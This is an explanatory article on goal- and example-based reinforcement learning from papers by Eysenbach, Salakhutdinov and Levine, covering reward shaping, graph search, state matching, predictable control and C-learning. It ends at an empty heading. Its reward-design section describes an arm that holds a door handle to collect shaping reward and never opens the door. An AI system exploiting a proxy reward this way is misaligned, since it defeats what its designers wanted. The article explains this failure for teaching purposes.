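# Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Benjamin Eysenbach on reinforcement learning from goals and examples

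## Why rewards are hard to write, and the ideas the papers build on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent might control a robot arm or a character in a game. After every action it receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Normally a person writes the rule that produces the rewards, called the reward function, which is the main link between what the person wanted and what the agent ends up doing.

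Between 2019 and 2022, computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, his doctoral student Benjamin Eysenbach, and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, and Google published six papers on training agents, some with other co-authors. In most of them, a person supplies a substitute for a hand-written reward function, such as a picture of the goal or examples of the finished job. Reward specification is the task of telling an agent what a person wants, whether through a reward function or a substitute. The papers make parts of this task easier, but it is less obvious how much of it they remove and how much they only shift elsewhere.

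### A reward for opening a door

For a robot arm that has to open a door, the simplest reward function gives 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. Even this needs a definition of "open", such as unlatched or past 60 degrees, and a way to measure it. In a simulator, the programmer can read the hinge's angle directly. With a real robot, somebody has to fit a sensor to the hinge or train a vision system to estimate the angle from a camera.

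A worse problem is that an untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random movement almost never turns a handle and pulls. The arm gets a reward of 0 each time, so training can't distinguish better movements from worse ones. Researchers call a reward like this sparse. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding terms that give partial credit for bringing the gripper near the handle, turning the handle, and each degree the door moves. Every added term needs its own measurement, and someone has to decide how much each one counts.

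Real shaped rewards get intricate quickly. Eysenbach (2025), in *Self-Supervised Agents*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces part of one for a neighbouring task, in which an arm picks up an object and puts it down at a target. The code comes from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks by Yu and colleagues. It reads the position of the object and of both fingers, then computes a reward for reaching:

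- While the fingers are 0.06 or more from the object horizontally (in the simulator's units of length), the reward is minus that horizontal distance, minus however far the fingers have strayed from their starting height.
- Inside 0.06, the reward is minus the straight-line distance to the object.
- Once the straight-line distance drops below 0.05, there is a small bonus for closing the gripper.

Further tests, each with its own tolerance, decide whether the arm has lifted, dropped or placed the object.

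This reward favors a sensible method, in which the arm moves across at constant height and then goes down. But the reward didn't need to specify how to do the task, and an arm that came in diagonally would score lower along the way for reasons unrelated to the object.

The formula also lowers the reward when the fingers first move inside the 0.06 circle. Suppose they start 0.15 above the object. At the edge of the circle, the reward is −0.06 per step. Just inside, the formula switches to straight-line distance, which is √(0.06² + 0.15²), or about 0.16, so the reward falls to −0.16. An agent that weighed only the next step or two would stay at the edge indefinitely, but one that looks further ahead has reason to accept the drop, since the reward rises back towards zero as the fingers come down.

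Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Say a designer gives the door-opening arm a reward of 0.1 for every step its gripper touches the handle and 1 for opening the door, which ends the attempt. If an attempt can last 100 steps, an arm that holds the handle can collect nearly 10, while one that opens the door promptly collects a little over 1, so even perfect training will produce an arm that holds the handle.

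This kind of failure is behind Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine's complaint in *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) that shaping can bias an agent towards a sub-optimal solution. They add that heavy shaping, like reliance on human demonstrations, can limit how good the agent becomes because it discourages novel solutions. For example, an arm that could hook the edge of a door already ajar would earn nothing for doing so from a reward term about the handle. They use this complaint as a premise for avoiding shaping and do not measure how much harm shaping does in practice.

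Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, focus on the person who has to write the reward function. The work is laborious and takes considerable technical skill, which they say has arguably limited reinforcement learning to applications with simple rewards and to users comfortable with mathematically defined ones. They compare it with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled data. A car detector detects cars because it learned from pictures of cars. The loss function, the formula that scores the detector's mistakes, might be exactly the same for an aeroplane detector, so someone who wants a new detector changes the pictures. Teaching a robot a new skill, however, means writing another reward function like the one above.

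They propose letting data define the task here too. For the door, the data would be observations with the door open. The person supplying them doesn't need to know how the robot could open it. Someone with two arms can open the door to collect examples for a one-armed robot, or find suitable pictures on the internet.

The comparison works well for describing the task but less well for describing how it is learned. A car detector receives the right answer for every training picture. An arm with a folder of open-door pictures has no record of the movements that led to them, and no signal for when its own door counts as open. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to infer when the agent has succeeded. Any replacement for the reward function must therefore do both of that function's jobs, defining success and giving the agent something to learn from long before it succeeds.

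### States, values and the Bellman equation

A state describes the world at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the handle and the angle of the door. In many of the experiments, it is just a camera image. An action is what the agent does next, for example a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network and is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.

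The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about a third of its value; with γ at 0.5, it counts for practically nothing. The choice of γ can change what the agent does, as it does for the arm at the edge of the 0.06 circle. With γ at 0.5, the total penalty for hovering forever is 0.12, which is less than the 0.16 penalty for the first step inward alone, so the best policy hovers. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for hovering rises to 6, while a ten-step descent totals less than 1, so descending is better.

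The Q-function puts a number on each choice. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q-function doesn't need to plan in any elaborate sense, because it can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value. The difficulty is to learn the function, and nearly all methods for doing so rest on the Bellman equation:

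$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and 𝔼 is the average over whatever is random. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action.

Suppose the arm is gripping the handle and two steps remain. Turning the handle earns a reward of 0. Pulling it then opens the door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Nothing follows the pull, so its value is 1. If γ is 0.9, the value of turning is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the handle slipped one time in five, ending the attempt with no reward, the value of turning would be 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72. Turning the handle earns no reward itself, but it has a high value because the equation includes the discounted value of the pull that follows.

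Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into a training procedure. The agent starts with bad guesses and corrects one at each step, so it can learn before an attempt ends. Suppose its current guess is 0.5 for turning and 1 for pulling. The right-hand side of the equation is then 0.9, so training moves the guess for turning from 0.5 towards 0.9. However, the agent is correcting one of its predictions with another. If its guess for pulling had been 0.6, training would have moved the value of turning towards 0.54, which is wrong, and later steps would have had to correct it. Several of the six papers keep this procedure but have the agent predict its chance of reaching a goal or succeeding at the task.

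### Old experience and new goals

Robots are slow and they break, so it matters how much an agent can learn from each attempt. A replay buffer stores past experience so that training can reuse it many times. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward, if there is one.

Old entries come from earlier versions of the agent's policy. An on-policy method can learn only from the behaviour of the current policy, so it must discard yesterday's attempts at the door. An off-policy method can also use data from earlier versions of the policy or from a different agent. Temporal-difference learning suits off-policy data well because an entry only has to record what happened after a given action in a given state. The agent can fill in the next action from its current policy.

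So far the arm has one task. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal state as a second input and tries to reach it. The same network can then open the door, close it or leave it half open, depending on the goal. Instead of writing a reward function full of distances and tolerances, the person giving the instructions supplies one observation of the world as it should be. The idea is much older than the six papers. The usual reference is Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work, which Eysenbach and colleagues cite in the search paper. Eysenbach traces the idea back further, through Laird and colleagues in the 1980s to Newell and colleagues in 1961.

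Giving the agent a goal does not by itself fix sparse rewards. If the goal is to open a door to 90 degrees and the arm never does, every attempt fails and the agent learns as little as before. Hindsight relabelling deals with this by replacing the original goal with one the agent actually reached. If the arm pushes the door to 20 degrees and gets stuck, the method changes the goal stored in the replay buffer from 90 degrees to 20, then trains on the attempt as a successful example. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the best-known version, hindsight experience replay, in 2017.

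Relabelling needs an off-policy method, because the agent learns about reaching 20 degrees from movements it chose while aiming for 90. It yields successes only at states the arm has visited, and whether learning to reach 20 degrees helps the agent reach 90 depends on how well the network generalises.

### The authors and the six papers

Eysenbach is first author of five of the papers. Lisa Lee and Eysenbach contributed equally to the sixth, on state marginal matching. According to Imbue's podcast interview page, *Ben Eysenbach, CMU* (2023), Levine and Salakhutdinov jointly advised his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and he was a student researcher at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. He is now an assistant professor at Princeton.

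Senkut and Haskaraman write in *Foresight as Infrastructure* that Salakhutdinov is still a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and was previously a vice president for generative AI research at Meta. The two are investors in Sooth, a forecasting company that Salakhutdinov founded with Yaser Sheikh in January 2026.

All six papers are joint work, so a reader can't take their claims about rewards and goals as Salakhutdinov's personal views. Eysenbach has also spoken about the programme individually. In the Imbue interview, he hoped that people might one day specify tasks to these agents by describing them in language, whereas existing methods use images of the desired outcome. In his 2025 slides, he asks how to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without the work of engineering rewards.

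The papers differ most usefully in what they ask of the person who wants something done:

- *Search on the Replay Buffer* asks for a goal state, and the agent plans a route to it through states it has already visited.
- *C-Learning* also asks for a goal state, and trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will reach it.
- *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* again asks for a goal state, and learns representations that show which actions make that state likely later on.
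- *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* asks for a target distribution, which sets how often the agent should be in each state.
- *Robust Predictable Control* asks for an ordinary reward function, and limits how much information the policy may take from its observations.
- *Replacing Rewards with Examples* asks for success examples, observations of the world with the task already done.

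## Three methods that keep a reward but change its source: graph search, state matching and predictable control

Three of the papers still train the agent with a reward at every step. Graph search uses the same reward for every task, and state matching derives the reward from a target distribution. In predictable control, a person writes the reward in the usual way, and the method adds a penalty for using information.

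### Searching through past observations

A goal-conditioned policy tends to reach nearby goals but fail to reach distant ones. *Search on the Replay Buffer* keeps the policy and gives it nearer goals. To get from the bedroom to the kitchen, an agent might aim for the bedroom door, then for a spot in the hall. Each waypoint is an observation already in its replay buffer.

Choosing waypoints takes a map with distances, which come from a very plain reward: −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and the attempt ends. There is no discounting, so an agent seven steps from the goal can do no better than a total of −7. The Q-function is then just a negative distance:

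$$Q(s,a,g) = -d(s,a,g)$$

Here d is the expected number of steps to goal g if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the shortest route. The same reward works for every goal and has no terms for grippers or handles.

Eysenbach and colleagues turn these distances into a route as follows:

1. Each of about 1,000 stored observations becomes a node in a graph.
2. The Q-function predicts the number of steps from each node to every other, and these predictions become the lengths of the edges.
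3. The method drops every edge longer than a cut-off, set at 3 steps, because the policy is reliable only over short distances.
4. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a graph, picks the waypoints. The policy heads for the nearest one and the search repeats as the agent moves.

If the graph has no route to the goal, the agent aims straight for it.

The second step is the weak point. A thousand nodes make about a million ordered pairs, many of which never came up in training. Suppose two spots on opposite sides of a wall are 20 steps apart, but the network predicts 2. A route through the wall then looks 18 steps shorter than it is, so Dijkstra's algorithm will tend to choose it, and the policy will walk into the wall. Eysenbach and colleagues call these false short edges "wormholes". An overestimate does less harm because the search can often find another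 route. The arm that held the door handle for reward had a similar problem, except that the mistake here is in a learned estimate rather than in something a person wrote.

They use two remedies. One is to predict a distribution over distances instead of a single number, because an unreachable goal is infinitely far away and an ordinary network can't output infinity. The network assigns probabilities to 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, with a last bin for everything beyond a limit. Training shifts the next state's distribution by one step. If the next state has a 60% chance of being 2 steps from the goal and a 40% chance of being 3, the current state should have a 60% chance of being 3 steps away and a 40% chance of being 4. Without distributional predictions, the method did worse than a random policy.

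The other remedy is an ensemble of three networks trained separately on the same data. The search uses their longest or average prediction, so one network's mistake is less likely to create a wormhole. This raised success by 10–20% on goals at least 10 steps away. But the networks have to be independent. When Eysenbach and colleagues let them share image-processing layers to save time, their errors became correlated and the wormholes came back.

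The main tests took place in simulated houses, where the agent saw a small panoramic image and could move north, south, east or west. For each distance from 2 to 20 steps, the researchers drew 30 pairs of start and goal, and they repeated the experiment with 5 random seeds. The agent succeeded if it got within 1 metre of the goal in 100 steps. The search agent succeeded about 90% of the time across the whole range, while the success rates of four earlier methods dropped quickly as the distance grew. The best of the four, by Savinov and colleagues, also searches a graph of past observations. Using that method's policy in the new one made no difference, but its distance estimates were worse at predicting which goals the policy could reach, so the new method's advantage seems to come from its better distance estimates.

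They also trained an agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones. With search, it reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away, while the same policy without search reached under 20%. For goals 20 steps away, the figures were 40% and close to 0%. The agent did have some information about each new house, because the researchers first collected 1,000 random observations there for it to search over.

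A person must still supply a test for arrival, which defines success and determines when the −1 rewards stop. The paper assumes a "state-identity oracle" that detects when the agent is close enough to the goal. In the houses, that meant within 1 metre, which is easy to check in a simulator because every coordinate is available. A real robot would need some way to judge whether two camera images show the same place. Supplying this test is much less work than designing a shaped reward.

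Wormholes remained a problem after the 2019 paper. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that a hard cut-off on edge length can break the graph into pieces when the estimates are noisy. They keep the long edges but penalise them steeply, so that an edge at the threshold counts as a thousand times its predicted length. On one giant maze, this raised an existing policy's success rate from 0.0% to 80.9% without retraining. On four object-manipulation tasks, the gain was only 0 to 2 percentage points, because the stored data held few states between start and goal. Results are still sensitive to the threshold. On another giant maze, success ranged from 1.1% to 78.6% depending on the settings, compared with 1.4% without search.

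*StructRL* (2026) is stricter and links two states only if the agent has moved from one to the other. This rules out wormholes, but also any real shortcut the agent hasn't yet taken. A real link can still mislead if the agent was lucky. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) study mazes with a teleporter that sends the agent to one of three exits at random, including one from which it can't reach the goal. A past attempt that came out near the goal makes the teleporter look like an excellent route. Their planner checks everywhere past attempts went after a given point, and avoids the point if some of them got stuck.

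### Matching a target distribution

A goal state describes only where an attempt should end. In the method of Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, a person supplies a target distribution, p\*(s), which sets the share of its time the agent should spend in each state. Writing ρ(s) for the share it actually spends there, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

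$$D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_s \rho(s)\left[\log \rho(s) - \log p^*(s)\right]$$

This is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of a "pseudo-reward":

$$r(s) = \log p^*(s) - \log \rho(s)$$

Suppose the target is for the agent to spend 25% of its time in some state. If it spends 50% there, the pseudo-reward is log(0.25/0.50), or −0.69. If it spends 5%, the pseudo-reward is log(0.25/0.05), or +1.61. At 25%, it is 0. The reward for a state therefore shrinks as the agent visits it more, which an ordinary reward function doesn't do. If the reward were log p\*(s) alone, the best policy would head for the most probable state and stay as close to it as possible.

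Because the pseudo-reward depends on the agent's own behaviour, Lee and colleagues treat training as a game between two players, a density model and a policy. The density model estimates how often the agent visits each state, and the policy learns to visit states where this estimate is low relative to the target.

If each player responds only to the other's latest move, the game can cycle. Suppose the target is to spend half the time in each of two rooms. The policy goes left, the density model learns that the agent is always on the left, the policy switches to the right, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of oscillation in a small grid world. They fixed it with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. The method keeps all the past policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each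 attempt. Choosing equally between a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right meets the target exactly, though either policy alone misses it badly. In practice the researchers sampled recent policies more often, since the earliest ones had barely been trained.

If nothing is known about which goals will come up later, the target distribution is uniform and the agent tries to visit everything. Someone who roughly knows the goals' probabilities can choose a better target. Lee and colleagues show that the target should be proportional to the square root of each goal's probability to minimize an upper bound on the expected number of attempts before the agent finds a goal. If the goal is in room A 80% of the time and room B 20%, the agent should split its time about 67 to 33. The bound is then 1.8 attempts, compared with 2 for either an 80–20 or an even split.

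The target can also include safety preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest giving low probability to states that are dangerous whatever the task, and in their simulated arm experiment they do this for states where a block has fallen off the table. This is appealing because a person could describe the dangers once and reuse the description for many tasks.

However, a low target still encourages some visits to a state. If p\* is 0.1% for a state and the agent never goes there, the pseudo-reward for going is positive and stays positive until the agent spends 0.1% of its time there. That may be fine if the state is a dropped block, but not if it is one in which the robot breaks its arm. A target of exactly zero would forbid the state, but its logarithm is minus infinity, which training can't use.

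The quota can be made tiny, and in the arm experiment it was, but the researchers did this by bringing back a reward function. They set the target proportional to exp(r), where r is an ordinary reward with a weight of 20 for keeping the block on the table, 1 for having the gripper near the block and 0.1 for a penalty on large movements. (The appendix prints the table term with the opposite sign from the one the main text requires.) Each extra point of reward multiplies the target by about 2.7, so a state with the block on the table gets roughly 485 million times the probability of an otherwise identical state with the block off it. Somebody still had to choose the weights, just as in reward shaping, but the reward now sets how the agent divides its time instead of being something to collect as much of as possible.

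To test exploration, the researchers had the agent train on the simulated arm and then find an unknown target position for the block. Its success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, and it needed a quarter as many attempts to match that method's performance. The researchers also trained policies in simulation for a three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob, then ran them on the real hand, with 100 attempts for each of 5 training runs. The hand turned the knob more, and through a wider range of angles, than it did with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that encourages random actions (p-values from 0.001 to 0.046).

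A smaller experiment in the appendix is more relevant to specifying behaviour. Lee and colleagues changed the target so that the block should spend more time on the left half of the table. Their agent's behaviour was about half as far from this target as soft actor-critic's. A simpler method based on counting visits did equally well, and no method matched the target fully. If the target also includes the safety preferences, the agent will follow those imperfectly too.

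Part of the difficulty is estimating how often the agent visits each state when a state has dozens of dimensions. Lee and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and tries to rebuild it, and took a poor reconstruction as a sign that the state was rare. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such scores as only proxies for density and uses normalizing flows, networks that compute density directly. It measures density only on selected dimensions to keep exploration on the relevant parts of the state, so a person also has to specify which parts are relevant.

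### Charging the agent for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, need an ordinary reward function, and their method doesn't make it any easier to write.

The agent has three learned parts. An encoder, φ, turns each observation into a short internal summary, z. The policy sees only the summary. A model, m, predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. Training then maximises a modified reward:

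$$\tilde r = r(s,a) + \lambda\left[\log m(z' \mid z,a) - \log \varphi(z' \mid s')\right]$$

The λ is the amount of reward subtracted per bit of information, and training adjusts it to keep the agent within an information limit that a person sets. The φ term subtracts reward for the information the encoder took from the new observation, and the m term adds back reward for whatever the model had already predicted.

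Suppose there are only a few possible summaries, and the encoder gives one of them a probability of 0.8 after seeing the new observation. If the model had also given it 0.8, the two terms cancel and there is no penalty. If the model had given it only 0.1, the penalty is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. A standard information bottleneck, the usual technique for limiting information, compares every summary with the same fixed distribution, so it penalizes even information the agent could have predicted.

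The penalty for using information is part of the reward, so it also feeds into the Q-function, and the agent learns to avoid situations it can't predict. Eysenbach and colleagues show this in a driving simulator. Agents limited to little information overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires precise knowledge of where the other cars are. When the researchers disabled overtaking, these agents left longer gaps. They used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and could avoid the penalty for those bits by staying more than 30 metres back.

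This looks like caution, although nobody wrote a reward term for following distance. The researchers did have to adjust the rewards by hand, though. In the overtaking task, the agent at first crashed often, so they added a penalty of 50 per crash. For the following task, they wrote a new reward, (x/2000)¹⁰ for a distance travelled of x, to encourage aggressive driving. Predictable behaviour can also be unsafe, since driving steadily off a cliff would take very few bits.

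The method's compression results are strong. The paper reports roughly five times the return (total reward) of a standard information bottleneck at the same number of bits. On a simulated two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned 3,562, nearly seven times the roughly 530 earned by the simpler bottlenecks. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations, earned 1,978.

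The robustness tests changed the conditions after training:

- **Missing observations.** The researchers deleted observations at random and the agent filled the gaps with its own predictions. All methods did about equally well with nothing missing, but the compressed policies earned more once a large share had gone.
- **Deliberate interference.** An adversary nudged a simulated four-legged robot towards the states where its policy would do worst. Policies using 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those using fewer stayed upright.
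- **A different body or floor.** Compressed policies coped better when the same robot became heavier or its surfaces more slippery. The researchers used much larger changes than earlier work, because ordinary reinforcement learning already handled small ones.

They also prove that a policy acting on predictions alone loses at most R√(C/2) in return compared with one that receives observations, where R is the highest possible return and C is the information used over a whole attempt. This bound is useful only when C is very small. At 0.3 bits per observation and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is about 30 bits, which makes the bound larger than R. The experiments are better evidence for robustness at that rate than the theorem is.

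In the transfer test, the agent first learned to push an object to different positions. The researchers then froze what it had learned and searched for one or two summaries that would lead it to complete a new task. Each summary started a run of 75 to 100 steps. This was much faster than learning from scratch on three new tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pressing a button and opening a drawer. But on the wall task, learning from scratch eventually did better.

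Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for, and think this is probably unavoidable. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) criticizes the method mainly for this, arguing that it performs poorly because its policies act on too little information about the state. The paper's alternative lets the policy use that information but rewards it for action sequences that are easy to predict, such as a regular gait. The paper reports better performance and robustness than the 2021 method on simulated walking and running tasks.

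Predictable control and state matching can reward nearly opposite behavior. An agent usually predicts rarely visited states badly, so the same unfamiliar corridor can earn a bonus under state matching with a uniform target and a penalty under predictable control's information budget. Yet both methods can make an agent more robust. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for spreading their visits over many states while doing an ordinary task. When the researchers put an obstacle on the best route, these agents often got past it because they had learned several ways to the goal. An agent that always takes one very predictable route may have no such alternative, although it should cope better with a faulty camera. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that spreading visits out can harm performance without limit when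 the aim is to avoid bad outcomes and not just to do well on average.

Eysenbach and colleagues note that the states most worth exploring may be the hardest to compress. They suggest that an agent could seek out information while it gathers experience, then rely on less of it when it trains the policy it will use.

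## Reaching a goal by predicting future states: C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning

The search agent in the simulated houses counted as having reached its goal once it was within 1 metre, a distance that a person had to choose. A reward of 1 when the agent's state equals the goal and 0 otherwise would avoid that choice, but *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) shows that this reward is useless in a world with continuous measurements and some randomness. For example, the chance that a door stops at exactly 90 degrees is zero. The correct Q-function is therefore zero for every action and every goal, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions.

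Hindsight relabelling hides the problem because it produces exact matches, which make the learned Q-values nonzero. But it is hard to say what those values mean. They can't be expected rewards, because the expected rewards are zero. They can't be probability densities (chances per unit of distance) either, because they stay between 0 and 1, while a density can exceed 1. For example, if the agent's whole world is half a metre long, the density must average 2 per metre. The paper concludes that nobody knows what quantity this popular technique optimises.

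### The future-state distribution

C-learning sets the reward aside and predicts where the agent will be. Imagine stopping the agent at a random later moment, with nearer moments more likely, and noting its state. The probabilities of the possible answers make up the future-state distribution, p₊, which obeys a recursive rule:

$$p_+(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_+(g \mid s',a')\right]$$

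The first term is the chance that the very next state is g, and the second covers everything after that. The next step gets a weight of 1 − γ, the one after it γ(1 − γ), and so on, which adds up to 1. (The definition printed earlier in the paper has one γ too many in each weight, so its weights add up only to γ.)

An example is a corridor with three squares, A, B and G, where an agent that reaches G stays there and γ is 0.9. From B, moving right puts the agent on G at the next step and every step after, so p₊ for G is 1. From A, moving right leads to B first, and that step has 0.1 of the weight, so p₊ for G is 0.9. If the agent waits one step at A and then moves right, p₊ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent whose goal is G should therefore choose the action with the higher p₊, which is moving right immediately. In a continuous world these numbers would be densities, but the rule is the same.

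### Learning it with a classifier

Estimating a density over camera images directly is very hard. C-learning trains a classifier on an easier question. Given a state, an action and some other state g, did g come from the future of that state and action, or is it a random state from the replay buffer? If p(g) is the share of g among the random states, a perfect classifier outputs

$$C(s,a,g) = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p_+(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}$$

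The odds, C/(1 − C), are then p₊/p(g), and multiplying them by p(g) recovers the density. Suppose G makes up half of the random states in the corridor. The classifier outputs 0.9/1.4 = 0.643 for moving right from A and 0.81/1.31 = 0.618 for waiting first. The odds are 1.8 and 1.62, so moving right is the better action. The agent does not need to estimate p(g), because it is the same for both actions.

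The simplest way to train the classifier is to look up which states followed each action in the recordings. That version is on-policy. The off-policy one needs only single steps. For each recorded step from s to s′, and a random state g, training maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\log C(s,a,s') + \log\left(1-C(s,a,g)\right) + \gamma\,w\,\log C(s,a,g)$$

- The first term labels the next state, s′, as a future state.
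- The second labels the random state, g, as random.
- The third labels the same g as a future state, with a weight that depends on w, the classifier's own odds for g one step later. To compute w, the method takes the next action from the current policy, aimed at g.

The third term is temporal-difference learning with odds in place of rewards. From B, the odds of G are 1/0.5 = 2. For the step from A to B, the randomly drawn state G therefore gets a weight of 1 as a random state and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 as a future state. The output that best fits these weights is 1.8/2.8, or 0.643 again. The agent can learn this from separate recordings of A to B and B to G, even if it has never gone from A to G in one trip.

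The policy then learns to choose actions that raise the classifier's output for whichever goal a person sets. Eysenbach and his co-authors prove that the procedure converges to the best policy when there are few enough states to list in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

### How well C-learning predicts and acts

The researchers tested C-learning on a 5 × 5 grid, where they could calculate the true distribution of future states. They added random noise to the agent's observed position so that no observation repeated exactly. They compared C-learning mainly with Q-learning, the standard temporal-difference method for Q-functions, with hindsight relabelling. Q-learning's error was more than three times as large as C-learning's when both methods predicted future states under the policy that had collected the data. When they predicted future states under a different policy,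 which matters more for learning from old data, C-learning's error was only 14% lower.

Q-learning's predicted densities also summed to less than 1, as expected from the theory, while C-learning's summed to 1. The shortfall was largest when most of the relabelled goals were random states. Oddly, Q-learning performed best at these settings, where it doesn't learn a proper density.

The theory also suggests how often people who still use Q-learning should relabel with a random state rather than the next state. C-learning's loss puts a weight of 1 − γ on next states and 1 + γw on random ones, and w averages 1 over random states. This makes the share of random states (1 + γ)/2, or 95% when γ is 0.9. In the grid world, the best share was close to this for a range of discount factors, and Q-learning with a badly chosen share did worse than predicting that all states were equally likely.

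The researchers tested C-learning on eight simulated robot tasks. It roughly matched the best earlier method on the simpler tasks and clearly beat all the earlier methods on tasks where an arm had to move an object. The arm learned to let go of an object and grasp it again, which usually requires an elaborate reward function. However, two of the object tasks, pushing a puck and opening a drawer, needed a mixture of the on-policy and off-policy losses. The researchers also tuned γ separately for each task, for both C-learning and its strongest competitor, and found that performance was more sensitive to γ than to any other setting.

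A person also helped specify the task by choosing which parts of the state counted as the goal. For a task with a pen in a robot hand, the goal was the pen's position but not its orientation. For a reaching task, it was the angles of the arm's joints but not their speeds.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from a technique in computer vision. Contrastive learning trains a network to give related inputs similar representations (lists of numbers) and unrelated inputs different ones. Here the related inputs are an action and a state that came after it. One encoder, φ, represents the current state and action, and another, ψ, represents the possible future state. Their inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, learns to equal the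 logarithm of C-learning's odds:

$$\varphi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

In the corridor, the inner product with G would be log 1.8, or 0.59, for moving right and log 1.62, or 0.48, for waiting. The training loop is short:

1. Draw 256 state–action pairs from the replay buffer, each with a state from later in the same attempt.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair with every later state, which gives a 256 × 256 table.
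3. Train the encoders to raise the 256 entries that belong together and lower the other 65,280.
4. Train the policy, on random goals from the buffer, to choose actions with a higher inner product.
5. Collect more attempts with the new policy and repeat.

C-learning is a special case of this approach, since it also learns to tell future states from random ones. It gets its labels partly from its own prediction at the next step, while the simpler 2022 method uses only states that actually followed. C-learning did better than the simpler method on three tasks and worse on others, and a method that added the two losses together was consistently among the best.

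The simplification can make the encoders underestimate the chance of reaching a goal, because the recorded futures come from attempts aimed at many different goals. Suppose the arm was next to the door 100 times but was heading for the window in 90 of them. The encoders will learn that the door seldom opens from there, although it might open nearly every time for an arm that was trying to open it. To prove that the policy improves, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter that discards an attempt if its actions would have been much more or less likely had the agent been aiming for the state it reached. The filter can hurt performance, so they leave it out of the main experiments, which means the proof doesn't apply to the method tested there.

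Even with the filter, the guarantee is weak because it allows the policy to get worse by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the filter's tolerance. The total reward can't exceed 1 in the setting of the proof, so at the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005.

### The implied rewards

Nobody writes a reward function for either method, but both papers work out which one the method maximises. For C-learning it is

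$$r_g(s,a) = \frac{p(s'=g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

and for contrastive reinforcement learning it is

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g \mid s,a)$$

C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning both reward the agent for the chance that its next state is the goal. For any one goal, the two rewards differ only by a constant factor, so they favour the same behaviour. The agent never computes either reward, and training uses no distance threshold. The benchmarks use thresholds, such as 5 centimetres for an object the arm has to move, only to score the finished policy.

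With these rewards, the agent keeps earning reward as long as it stays at the goal, which a person supplying a goal image might not realize. With γ at 0.9, a route that reaches the goal on the next step and then leaves for good scores 0.1, while one that takes ten steps and then stays scores 0.39. The graph-search reward of −1 per step until arrival would score the first route higher. Staying at the goal makes sense if the person wants a door open, but not for a task like ringing a bell, where a single image can't show what the person wants.

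A person using C-learning writes no reward function but still has to choose the discount factor, which sets how much later states count, and finds the right value by trying several. Eysenbach and colleagues set it to 0.3 on a task that moves a robot hand and to 0.99 on most of the arm tasks. At 0.3, being at the goal ten steps from now counts for about one fifty-thousandth as much as being there at the next step.

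### Images, mazes and a yellow table

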